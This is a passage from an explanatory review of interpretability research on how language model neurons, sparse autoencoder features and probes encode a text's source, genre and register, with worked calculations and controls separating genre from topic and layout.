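Eight randomly chosen neurons reached 0.76, so a decent score from a few neurons doesn't show that they have a special role. The gap over random neurons is widest at *k* = 1.

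With *k* = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. It has almost no capacity to construct the answer itself, so a high score means that the model contains a neuron that separates the two classes in the test data. Failure at *k* = 1 is harder to interpret. The network may store more properties than it has neurons by using each neuron for several of them, which is called superposition. Or the property may be a union of narrower ones. For example, a model could have one neuron for patent claims and another for descriptions of drawings, and neither alone would detect every patent passage.

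### Neurons for patents and for Go code

Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that were good at identifying which corpus a text came from. They call them context neurons because each is active on most tokens of one kind of text and on few others. The researchers checked this by recording the neurons' activations on every token, since a neuron that responds only to the word "embodiment" would also have a high average activation on patents. One neuron was active across US patent documents and rarely elsewhere.

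Another neuron, in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model, was active on code written in Go. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but this neuron responded to it only in Go. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons help to disambiguate tokens. In Go, "return" often precedes two values, such as a result and an error, while in C it usually precedes one. The Go neuron could supply the information from earlier text that the model needs to choose between these continuations.

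These neurons don't follow the source label exactly. Many of the code neurons stop firing inside code comments, even though the comments are in the same GitHub file. A neuron for French responds to French names in non-French text. A document's source is the same at every token, but these neurons' activations change with the language used at each point, so they are closer to register detectors, at least for code.

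Topic may contribute as well. Patents, court opinions and medical abstracts differ in subject as much as in origin, and Gurnee and colleagues did not compare their source probes with a word-count classifier. Activations can differ clearly by subject even when the texts share a source. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave exam questions from a single benchmark to four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured the spread of the activation values at a question's last token. Mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities produced distinguishable curves.

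### Switching a neuron off

To test whether a model uses its context neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set one neuron to zero on every token and measured the change in loss, the average penalty for prediction errors. Loss rose on the kind of text the neuron responds to and barely changed on other kinds, so the model's predictions depended on these neurons.

How much the models depended on any one neuron varied greatly with size. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion.

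The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, and the effect is 40 times smaller. This is roughly what would happen if the larger model spread the same work over proportionally more neurons, but with only two models, the near match could easily be a coincidence. Gurnee and colleagues describe one way this spreading could happen. A small model may have a single neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A large model could likewise have several French neurons, each responding to some of the French text. Some may also be near-duplicates, so that the others compensate for the loss of one.

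The 0.2% therefore measures the importance of only one neuron, and the model may rely far more than that on knowing that a text is in French. Removing all the French neurons together would give a better estimate. The figures are also for a difference in language, which changes nearly every word. English patents and scientific papers share most of their vocabulary, so a neuron that tells them apart helps less with a typical token.

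In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied the smallest Pythia model, using copies saved at many points in its training. They looked for neurons that distinguish German from English and found 229 that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point. Holding most of these neurons at their average value for English text had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions. Many detected German well only briefly, early in training.

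Disabling one neuron had a much larger effect, raising the finished model's loss on German by over 10%. Part of this effect was direct, because the neuron raises the probability of common German tokens. The rest came through neurons in later layers that detect common German sequences and predict the next token, but only when the German neuron is active. Disabling the German neuron more than doubled the loss on three-token sequences that Quirke and colleagues had chosen because they depended on it.

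For much of training, a probe would have found that the neuron was an excellent German detector, even though the model barely used it. The neuron had reached an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th saved copy of the model, but disabling it at the 20th made the model only 0.4% worse on German text. The effect did not pass 10% until around the 100th.

### Why a single meaning is hard to prove

A good score on a test set doesn't show that a neuron responds to only one thing. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of patent tokens and 1% of all other tokens (invented figures). In a test set that is one-ninth patents, 92% of its activity falls on patents. In a larger collection that is 2% patents, only 65% does.

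Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of arXiv papers. Its F1 was above 0.95, but by raw count, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section titles, which are too rare among randomly chosen tokens to lower the score.

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can also mislead. One neuron in the smallest model responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors", but over 10 billion tokens of the Pile, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words starting with "Schönhe". Anyone who checked only those 20 would have concluded that the neuron detects one German word stem.

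To prove that the patent neuron responds only to patent text, researchers would have to search billions of tokens for exceptions and decide whether cases such as a news article quoting a patent claim count. Gurnee and colleagues say that their context neurons appear to have a single meaning, but they do not claim to have proved it.

### Larger models and routed models

The Pythia results date from 2023 and cover seven models from one family, all trained on the same data. Even the largest is small by current standards. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to carry over to much larger models, but the fall from 8% to 0.2% is a reason to doubt that single neurons remain the right units to study. Sparse autoencoders, which search for directions instead of neurons, are one alternative.

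In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several parallel networks called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports no specialisation by source among Mixtral's experts. At every layer, arXiv papers, PubMed abstracts and philosophy papers were distributed among the experts in very similar proportions. The router appeared to assign tokens by syntax instead, for example by sending code indentation to the same experts.

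*OLMoE* (2024) describes more specialisation in a model with 64 experts per layer, of which eight handle each token. One expert in the first layer received nearly all the arXiv tokens, whereas even routing would have sent it 12.5% of them. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, studied the same model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and found that experts received tokens from the Pile's subsets in close to their overall proportions. They also took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted the use of each expert and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one for a specialist in a single domain and about 17 for random features.

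The two accounts of OLMoE are compatible if a few experts specialise and most don't. Neither is evidence against activations encoding source, because a model could clearly represent that a text is a patent and still route patents to every expert. Training usually penalises a router for using experts unevenly, and Lasy and colleagues point out that this pushes it to spread a long stretch of similar text across experts.

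### How much the text alone gives away

Activations may make a text's source easier to extract, but they can't add information about it. The accuracy of a good text classifier therefore helps us interpret a high probe score.

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier with 160 million parameters to identify the source of a text. With six sources (arXiv, GitHub, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and two collections of web pages), it was right 98.25% of the time. Four of those six are also among Gurnee and colleagues' nine sources. On sources this distinct, a probe can be almost no more accurate than a text classifier. The classifier started out as a language model, though, so it is not a fully independent baseline, and a simple word counter might have done worse.

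Mansour and Heckel also tried to tell apart corpora that are much more alike. C4 and FineWeb both consist of filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Random guessing between the two would be right half the time.

| Text and method | Accuracy, C4 against FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original text, trained classifier | 87% |
| Text reworded sentence by sentence by GPT-4o-mini | 83% |
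| Text reworded with less formatting | 66% |
| Original text with line breaks and list marks removed | 72% |
| Original text, word counts only | 63% |
| Original text, two machine learning researchers | 63% |

Word counts perform much worse here than the trained classifier, and much of the difference comes from formatting left over from each team's page processing. A pair such as C4 and FineWeb would therefore be a more demanding test of activations than patents and code. If a probe on a frozen model could separate the two much better than word counts can, the model would have to be representing something subtler than vocabulary.

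The text a model generates also reveals which corpus it was trained on. Mansour and Heckel prompted three models, each trained on a different web corpus, with a single token. A classifier trained on the original corpora identified the correct one for 89% of the generated texts, making it about as accurate as it was on real texts. When they did the same with a model trained on a mixture of books, code, web pages and Wikipedia, the proportions of the four in its output were close to those in its training data. This fits the mixture formula, in which a prompt with almost no evidence leaves each source near its prior probability.

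### Whether the model has seen the text before

Recognising that a text is a patent is different from knowing whether that particular patent was in the training data. Gurnee and colleagues mention that context neurons could help a model detect whether an input comes from its training distribution, but a patent filed last week would activate the patent neuron just as well as an old one. If a coin toss decides which of two similar patents goes into the training data, nothing in their text reveals which one was chosen. The model's weights might, because they depend on the training data, so activations could contain information about the choice that the text lacks.

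Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, trained a linear probe to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. They collected texts that the model could not have seen, mostly by choosing ones published after its release or by generating new ones. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half of these texts and trained the probe on the copy's activations to tell that half from the rest. Then they applied the probe to the original model's activations on texts that might have been in its training data.

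Liu and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one (50% is chance). The AUC was 66–70% on Wikipedia passages and 57–60% on scientific abstracts. These scores are modest, and the test data probably inflate them. The Wikipedia passages from the training data describe events before 2017, while the unseen ones describe events from 2023 onwards. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a word-count classifier with no access to any model identified 95% of the older passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Liu and colleagues' probe identified at most 20% of the older passages.

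The probe's training data did not contrast old texts with new ones, so the probe wasn't simply detecting dates. It may still have detected the model's general familiarity with a period, since a model's training data covers 2015 better than 2023 whether or not it includes a given page. A cleaner test used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on known benchmark questions. The probe scored 54% on one benchmark and 52% on the other, barely above chance, though the model had seen those questions only once or twice. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can properly measure such a detector's false alarm rate without a fair sample of texts that could have been in the training data but weren't.

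### When the model learned a fact

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, provide better evidence that activations record when a model learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the wording of a question gave no clue to when the model had learned the answer. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the facts about one group after another. Then they asked about each person in a question format that was not used in fine-tuning, and recorded the activations.

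The average activations for the six groups lined up along one direction in the order the model was trained on them. A linear probe distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not been trained on. When the researchers mixed all six groups together from the start of training, accuracy fell to 50%, as expected if the probe was detecting training order.

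The direction mainly tracks how recently the model was trained on the material. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the earlier groups again, that group moved to the most recent end of the direction. Even after 30 more passes through all the groups in mixed order, a newly trained probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with 63% accuracy.

Training order can confound source probes. If developers train a model on web pages first and court opinions last, a probe that separates the two may partly be detecting how recently the model learned the material. Researchers could detect this problem with a second model trained on the same documents in shuffled order, but not with a text classifier.

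## Sparse autoencoder features that respond to document type

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first choosing labels, which they need for training a probe or looking for context neurons. They work out afterwards what each direction, or feature, in the SAE's dictionary responds to. Some features respond to legal language, computer code or informal speech. The evidence that features represent document type is better for groups than for single features, because a single feature that seems to represent a document type often turns out to detect a symbol or phrase common in it.

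### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on saved activations from a frozen language model. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

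x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, which makes x̂ a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes features in proportion to their strength, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

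The sparsity penalty also removes weak signals. Suppose the other features have accounted for most of an activation, and the remainder extends a distance *p* along one feature's unit-length direction. Giving that feature strength *f* leaves a squared error of (p − f)² along that direction and adds a penalty of λf. The total is smallest at f = p − λ/2, or at zero if *p* is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a remainder of 5 gets a strength of 4, while a remainder of 0.8 gets zero. The features would therefore miss a signal of 0.8 even if it were present on every token of a long court opinion, though they would register a signal of 5 on a single bracket. Many newer SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the strongest few features, which also discards weak signals.

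### Deciding what a feature stands for

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, the layer's 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language, web requests, DNA sequences and nutrition statements. Other features respond to a common word in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose. Since "the" appears in every kind of text, this feature has to depend on the earlier text, as the Go neuron does. But it does not activate on any other word in the same mathematical paper. If a model's dictionary has separate features for "the", "is" and "let" in mathematics, none of them represents mathematical prose as a whole.

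Features have no names after training. The usual way to name one is to read the texts that activate it most strongly, which a language model can do. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the language model is given ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, then writes a label for what the activating phrases have in common.

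Labels based on a few examples can be wrong, so it helps to check a feature's behaviour across whole corpora. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that shows a feature's strongest examples next to the classes of all the texts that activate it. The tool also plots a classifier's predicted probabilities against the feature's strength. One feature responds to descriptions of statistics from sporting events and is closely associated with articles that the classifier correctly identifies as sport. A detector of match reports and a detector of match scores would look much the same on these displays. The tool also accepts new text, so a user could distinguish the two by entering a poem full of scores.

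A feature labeled with a document type may be more active in one corpus than another because the texts are longer. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) compared features on pairs of chatbot answers, one of which human raters had preferred. A feature labeled "legal and formal language" was more active in the rejected answers. These were not legal documents, but they were longer (49 tokens on average, against 38) and often included quotations and references. Across the pairs, this feature and others like it tracked the difference in length much more closely than features for the harmful subject matter did.

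Researchers can also multiply a feature's direction by the model's output weights to see which next tokens the feature directly makes more likely. A feature for legal prose should favour words like "plaintiff", while one that favours only a closing bracket probably has a narrower function. This calculation leaves out effects that pass through later layers, and measuring those requires ablation or steering. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) combines several of these checks to find features for writing behaviours in machine-written books. It draws up possible labels from a corpus, finds candidate features and narrows them down by when they activate. It then tests the remaining features with interventions and examines their activations token by token. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory.

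### Lobes of features in Gemma-2-2B

If document type is spread over many narrow features, those features should tend to fire in the same documents. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features that fire together, which they call "lobes" by analogy with the brain. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and applied an SAE with about 16,000 features to the residual stream at layer 12. On average, 41 features were active at each token.

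Li and colleagues took up to 1,024 tokens from each document and divided them into blocks of 256. They counted two features as firing together if both exceeded a strength of 1 somewhere in the same block, even 200 tokens apart. This makes the method sensitive to properties of a passage as well as single words.

They measured how strongly two features go together with the phi coefficient. Suppose features A and B have these counts over 1,000 blocks (invented figures):

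| | B fires | B doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A doesn't fire | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Phi multiplies the two cells where the features agree, subtracts the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (80 × 860 − 20 × 40) / √(100 × 900 × 120 × 880) ≈ 0.70

A phi of 1 means the two features always fire in the same blocks, and 0 means they are unrelated. If A and B were unrelated, they would fire together in about 12 blocks instead of 80.

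Li and colleagues also tried four other measures, including the share of blocks in which two features agree, which is 0.94 here. That measure is misleading for rare features. If two features each fire in 10 of the 1,000 blocks and never together, they still agree in 98% of blocks, while their phi is about −0.01.

The researchers then used spectral clustering, which treats the features as a network, with phi as the strength of each link. It divides the network into a chosen number of groups while cutting as little link strength as possible. With two groups, the features split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English half mostly divided into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers.

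To interpret the groups, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model, recorded which group had the largest share of its features firing in each block, and tallied the results by Pile subset. The clustering did not use the subset names, so the match between groups and subsets is a real finding. Chat comments and parliamentary proceedings both activated the dialogue group more than the others. The two presumably have few subjects in common, which suggests that the group reflects register. The split between code and English is weaker evidence of sensitivity to register, since the two differ greatly in symbols and vocabulary.

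Clustering by phi ignores the features' directions, so Li and colleagues could test whether features in the same lobe point in similar directions. They clustered the features again by the angles between their directions and measured how much information the two clusterings shared. This was 954 standard deviations above the amount after shuffling the cluster labels. They also trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy on held-out features was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions.

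These figures show that the match is not due to chance, but they are a poor measure of how close it is. With this many features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. For example, a correlation of only 0.1 across 16,000 independent items would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. Chance is also easy to rule out. If features for programming symbols point one way and features for English words another, both tests will succeed even if no feature represents code as a kind of document. Li and colleagues themselves ask whether single features are the most natural unit to study.

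### Describing whole documents

Jiang and colleagues used SAE features to describe documents instead of models. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B, applied an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 50, and recorded each feature's highest activation on any token. Each document is then represented by one number per feature, and about 61,500 of the features have readable labels. The documents can come from any source because the language model only reads them.

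Jiang and colleagues looked for what distinguishes one collection from another by calculating the share of documents in each that activate each feature and finding the largest differences. They tested this on two sets of texts with known differences: a single model's answers to the same questions in different tones, and film descriptions labelled by genre. GPT-5 then rated how well the feature labels matched the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The table gives an example for each rating.

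| True difference | Label of the most distinctive feature | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Casual tone | Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns | 1 |
| Organised tone | Q/A transition points in educational content | 0.5 |
| Imaginative tone | Groups gathering to share stories and experiences | 0 |
| Action films | Action movie plot developments and dramatic confrontations | 1 |
| Romance films | Will they/won't they writing tropes | 0.5 |
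| Musical films | Constructing or developing a creative scenario | 0 |

The average rating for the top five features was 0.8 for tone and 0.75 for film genre. The tone result is better evidence for features that track register, because the texts in every tone answered the same questions and topic therefore barely varied. However, a model told to sound casual may exaggerate the style. The film result mostly reflects topic, because the texts were all film descriptions that differed in plot.

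Jiang and colleagues also searched 5,000 Pile documents for features with dissimilar labels that fire in the same documents. Features for questions and answers fired alongside features for software, in texts that looked like Stack Exchange discussions. Features for biography fired alongside features for category lists, in Wikipedia articles that included their category data. A source can therefore be recognisable from an unusual combination of format and topic, even if no single feature represents Stack Exchange or Wikipedia.

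Keeping only the highest strength means that one token is enough to count a feature as active for the whole document. A forum thread that quotes one sentence of a patent would get the same mark for patent language as a patent. Longer documents also give every feature more chances to fire.

### Features that respond to symbols

A 2026 series of blog posts looked at which tokens activate features for particular kinds of text. The first part, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, used SAEs for four layers of the 124-million-parameter model GPT-2 Small. The author wrote ten texts for each of seven categories: mathematics, Python code, social media, web addresses, non-English text, formal prose and conversation. A feature's specialist score for a category was the number of texts in that category that activated it strongly, minus the number of texts outside the category that did.

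Features for social media, mathematics and Python scored between 5 and 10 out of a possible 10, while those for the other four categories scored 1 or 2. The author reports a specialist feature for every category at every layer, but any positive score counted, so a feature that fired on one formal text and nothing else would have qualified.

The mathematics feature fired mainly on operators such as "+" and "=". The Python feature fired on "):" at the end of function definitions and on keywords such as "for". Both also fired in other categories wherever the same symbols appeared. The author concluded that specialist features detect syntax more than meaning.

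The search method made this result more likely, however. For each category, the author considered only the five features with the highest peak activation. This favours features that spike on one symbol over features that are moderately active throughout a text, so the search could easily have missed a steady feature for formal prose. The evidence is also thin, because the author used only 70 synthetic texts and chose and scored the features on the same texts.

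The post also describes an easy mistake to make when averaging SAE features. At first, the author averaged the activations over all tokens, including padding, before applying the SAE, and found almost no specialists. Suppose a feature's value before ReLU is 9 on one token and −1 on nine others. Applying the SAE to each token and then averaging gives 0.9, but averaging first gives 0, so the feature appears inactive.

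The third part of the series, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compared GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times larger. It used 688 texts, most of them from sets that expressed the same idea in different surface forms, such as a calculation in symbols and in prose. If specialist features tracked meaning, different forms of an idea should share them. On average, the overlap between two forms (shared specialists divided by all specialists for either form) was only 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma. About a third of the pairs of forms shared none.

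The complete lists of features showed a different pattern. In GPT-2 Small, the lists for texts on the same topic had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.14 for texts on different topics. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no active features in common.) The gap was smaller in Gemma, at 0.13, and topic clusters appeared only at the final layer the author tested.

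These results don't rule out document-type features. Surface form is a large part of register, so a feature that responds to a text's form and ignores its subject could be a register feature. The results do show that a label such as "mathematics" can be badly misleading. A more direct problem for the idea is that in Gemma, the formal texts overlapped with the conversational ones instead of forming their own cluster. Formal prose is a good test of whether a model's features capture register without distinctive symbols, because it has none.

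### One token at a time

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the standard SAE is badly suited to properties that last. Their argument starts from the loss. Minimising a loss is equivalent to maximising exp(−loss), and a charge that adds up over tokens turns into a product:

P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖f₁‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖f_T‖₁)

Here fₜ is the list of feature strengths at token *t*, and ‖fₜ‖₁ is their sum. In Bayesian terms, the product is the SAE's prior, its built-in assumption about which feature strengths are likely. The product has a separate factor for each token, so the tokens are independent under this prior. Finding a legal feature active at token 100 of a document therefore doesn't change the probability that it is active at token 101, although in a real court opinion it would almost certainly be active there too.

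The data can still override an assumption like this. The activation at token 101 already reflects the earlier text, so the encoder can switch the legal feature on again. Lubana and colleagues tested how well this works on activations from a model reading simple children's stories. They split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts of equal energy, then measured how closely different codes matched each part, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

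| Code | Match with slow part | Match with fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs (three kinds) | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Part predicted from earlier text | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Sparse code for the remainder | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The last two rows come from the researchers' own design, which predicts as much of each activation as it can from earlier tokens (the slow part) and uses sparse features only for the rest (the fast part). Standard SAEs mainly capture the fast part, but they also pick up some of the slow part.

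Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the directions in standard SAEs carry more lasting information than the independence argument might suggest. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with no built-in preference for persistence. After a feature fired, they measured how strongly later activations still pointed along its direction, compared with the average for all tokens. This signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so something about the document as a whole was sustaining it.

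The signal persists in the model's activations, but an SAE feature can still fail to activate if the signal is too weak. Luo and colleagues found evidence that SAEs lose information this way. Adding feature strengths from earlier tokens reduced the SAE's reconstruction error, but not when those strengths came from unrelated documents.

Their alternative gives each feature a running state:

s(t) = c · s(t − 1) + (1 − c) · a(t)

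Here *a(t)* is the feature's new strength at token *t*, and *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns for each feature. With *c* = 0.99, half of the old state remains after 69 tokens. After training, most features faded quickly. The researchers also joined exam questions from different subjects into one text and trained probes to identify the current subject. A probe that used the slowest-fading features did nearly as well as one that used features picked with the subject labels.

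Bhalla and colleagues trained a fifth of their SAE's features to stay similar from one token to the next. They tested it on a text that joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active features included ones labelled "Formal language" and "Historical literature and academic writing". The set of active features changed clearly where one passage ended and the next began, though some features stayed active in later, unrelated passages.

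The four passages differ as much in topic as in genre, and the larger tests by both teams used exam subjects or similar labels. These studies therefore show that slow features track topic well, but provide only weak evidence that they track document type. A better test would be to join a news report and a forum thread about the same trial.

### Descriptions in plain English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences instead of as a list of feature strengths. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance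 in the activations.

The published descriptions mention document type. After Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation began with "Limerick/poem structure" and then mentioned an informal, playful poetry collection. Descriptions of activations from other texts include "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context" and a reference to the format of an Indian chemistry exam.

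This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the describing model had learned to mention genre before the main training began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries written by another Claude model, which they had asked to list the features most useful for predicting the next words. Their instructions suggested several kinds of feature, including "Domain/genre signals" and "Stylistic/register patterns".

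The descriptions also contain errors. One calls a couplet a limerick and quotes a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, so "poem" is more reliable than "limerick". Removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify any single claim.

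Editing a description gives a more direct test. The researchers changed every reference to a rabbit in the couplet's description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half of the attempts, the model changed its rhyme to suit the mouse. Changing "poem" to "patent" in the same way would show whether the model uses the genre in the description when it writes the next line.

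## Telling genre apart from topic, layout and surface cues

In most experiments described so far, texts of different genres also differed in topic and layout. A patent and a forum thread have different subjects, headings and line lengths, so a probe can separate them without using anything a linguist would call genre or register. Researchers can check for this by testing classifiers on unusual combinations, such as legal prose about video games, and scores often fall sharply. Genre classifiers lost 16 to 30 points on an unfamiliar topic, and a probe meant to detect when a model is being tested mostly responded to the layout of test questions.

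### When topic and register go together

Suppose researchers train a probe to distinguish legal register from forum register, using a corpus in which all the legal texts are about contracts and all the forum texts are about games. For simplicity, let each activation contain two relevant numbers, one for register (+1 for legal, −1 for forum) and one for topic, which is a stronger signal (+3 for contracts, −3 for games).

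In this corpus the numbers for register and topic always have the same sign, so register predicts the labels no better than topic does. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives each number a weight proportional to its strength, for example 0.1 for register and 0.3 for topic. The probe classifies a text as "legal" if its score is positive.

| | About contracts | About games |
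|---|---|---|
| Legal prose | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 (legal) | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 (forum) |
| Forum talk | −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 (legal) | −0.1 − 0.9 = −1.0 (forum) |

The probe classifies every text in the corpus correctly, but it misclassifies every legal text about games and every forum text about contracts. If researchers add those two combinations to the training data in equal numbers, topic no longer predicts the label, and the best weight for topic is zero.

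The activations contained the register number throughout. A probe's failure on a new topic shows what the probe learned, but the model may still represent register well.

A good predictor would use topic as evidence of genre, so testing whether genre can be read from activations with topic held constant sets a stricter standard than next-word prediction requires. It is still the right test of whether a direction represents genre.

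### Six controls

| Control | What researchers do | Explanation it tests | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched topics | Give every genre the same mix of topics | The probe reads topic | Differences finer than the topic labels |
| Held-out topics | Test on topics absent from the training texts | The probe relies on the vocabulary of particular topics | Layout that a genre keeps on every topic |
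| Matched length | Sample texts so that each class has the same spread of lengths | The probe reads length | Every cue other than length |
| Rewritten layout | Put the same content into another format, or strip the formatting | The probe reads templates, lists or punctuation | Habits of whoever does the rewriting |
| Word-count baseline | Train a classifier on word frequencies alone | Vocabulary explains the score | Word order and similarities between words |
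| Random-weight model | Repeat the probe on an untrained copy of the network | The input words and the network's structure explain the score | Word meanings learned in training |

The first four controls change the texts, and the last two provide a score to compare with the probe's. One control can't replace another. A probe could easily beat the untrained-network baseline and still rely on topic, because a network learns a lot about topic during training. Similarly, testing a court-opinion probe on new areas of law wouldn't reveal that it had learned to detect numbered paragraphs.

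### Genre on an unfamiliar topic

Researchers need texts labelled by both genre and topic to measure how much a genre classifier depends on topic. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, collected 1.7 million texts in six genres, each from a different source: opinion articles, Stack Exchange instructions, newswire reports, personal blogs, Wikipedia articles and Amazon reviews. To label topics, they trained a separate model on 2.3 million .uk web pages. It found 25 topics, such as health, sports and law, and they used it to score every text on each.

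For a topic such as health, they trained one classifier on the texts in each genre with the highest health scores and another on those with the lowest. The two training sets were the same size and had the same balance of genres. They tested both classifiers on the same new health texts, 300 from each genre.

They also controlled for layout. Each text was a 1,000-character window from a random place in the document, so the question that opens a Stack Exchange page could not reveal the page's source. They removed all numbers and punctuation.

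The table shows F1 scores (out of 100) averaged over the 25 topics. Guessing would score about 17. The last column shows the scores when machine-written texts on the test topic are added to the off-topic training set.

| Model and training texts per genre | On-topic training | Off-topic training | Off-topic plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
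| BERT-large, 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |

BERT-large did better with 30 on-topic texts per genre than with 1,000 off-topic ones. But every off-topic score was far above chance, so the classifiers learned something about genre (or source) that carries over to new topics.

The drop could have two causes. The classifiers may have mistaken topic for genre by learning false cues, for example that words about music mean a review, because Amazon reviews in this corpus are often about entertainment. Or they may never have learned the true genre cues for the new topic, such as how people write a review of a medical product.

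To fill the gap, Roussinov and Sharoff trained a small text generator for each genre on off-topic texts only, then gave it keywords from the test topic. The resulting synthetic texts recovered 3 to 6 points on average and raised the score on one topic from 57.6 to 73.0. Texts generated without control over the topic made no real difference, and neither did on-topic texts with shuffled genre labels. The method helped least where a topic occurred almost entirely in one genre. For example, nearly all the legal texts in this corpus were news reports, so the generators had little to learn from.

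These experiments fine-tuned the models, so they don't measure what frozen activations contain. But topic would also help a probe trained on the same labels to predict them. The genre labels are also source labels, and removing punctuation leaves other writing habits of Amazon reviewers in the text.

### Asking a language model to ignore the topic

Large language models can also classify texts from a few labelled examples in the prompt (in-context learning). In an informal test by Roussinov and Sharoff, ChatGPT chose between two genres correctly 83% of the time when the examples matched the topic of the test text, but only 42% of the time when they did not, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. They had asked it to list criteria for telling the two classes apart, and one was "Class 1 texts provided are about musicians and their careers".

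Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, repeated this more systematically with six models on the same corpus. Each model made 250 test decisions per prompt, so a difference of two or three points means little. The table shows losses and recoveries in percentage points for four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy with on-topic examples | Lost with off-topic examples | Recovered when told to judge genre | Recovered with detailed instructions |
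|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 21.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 13.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
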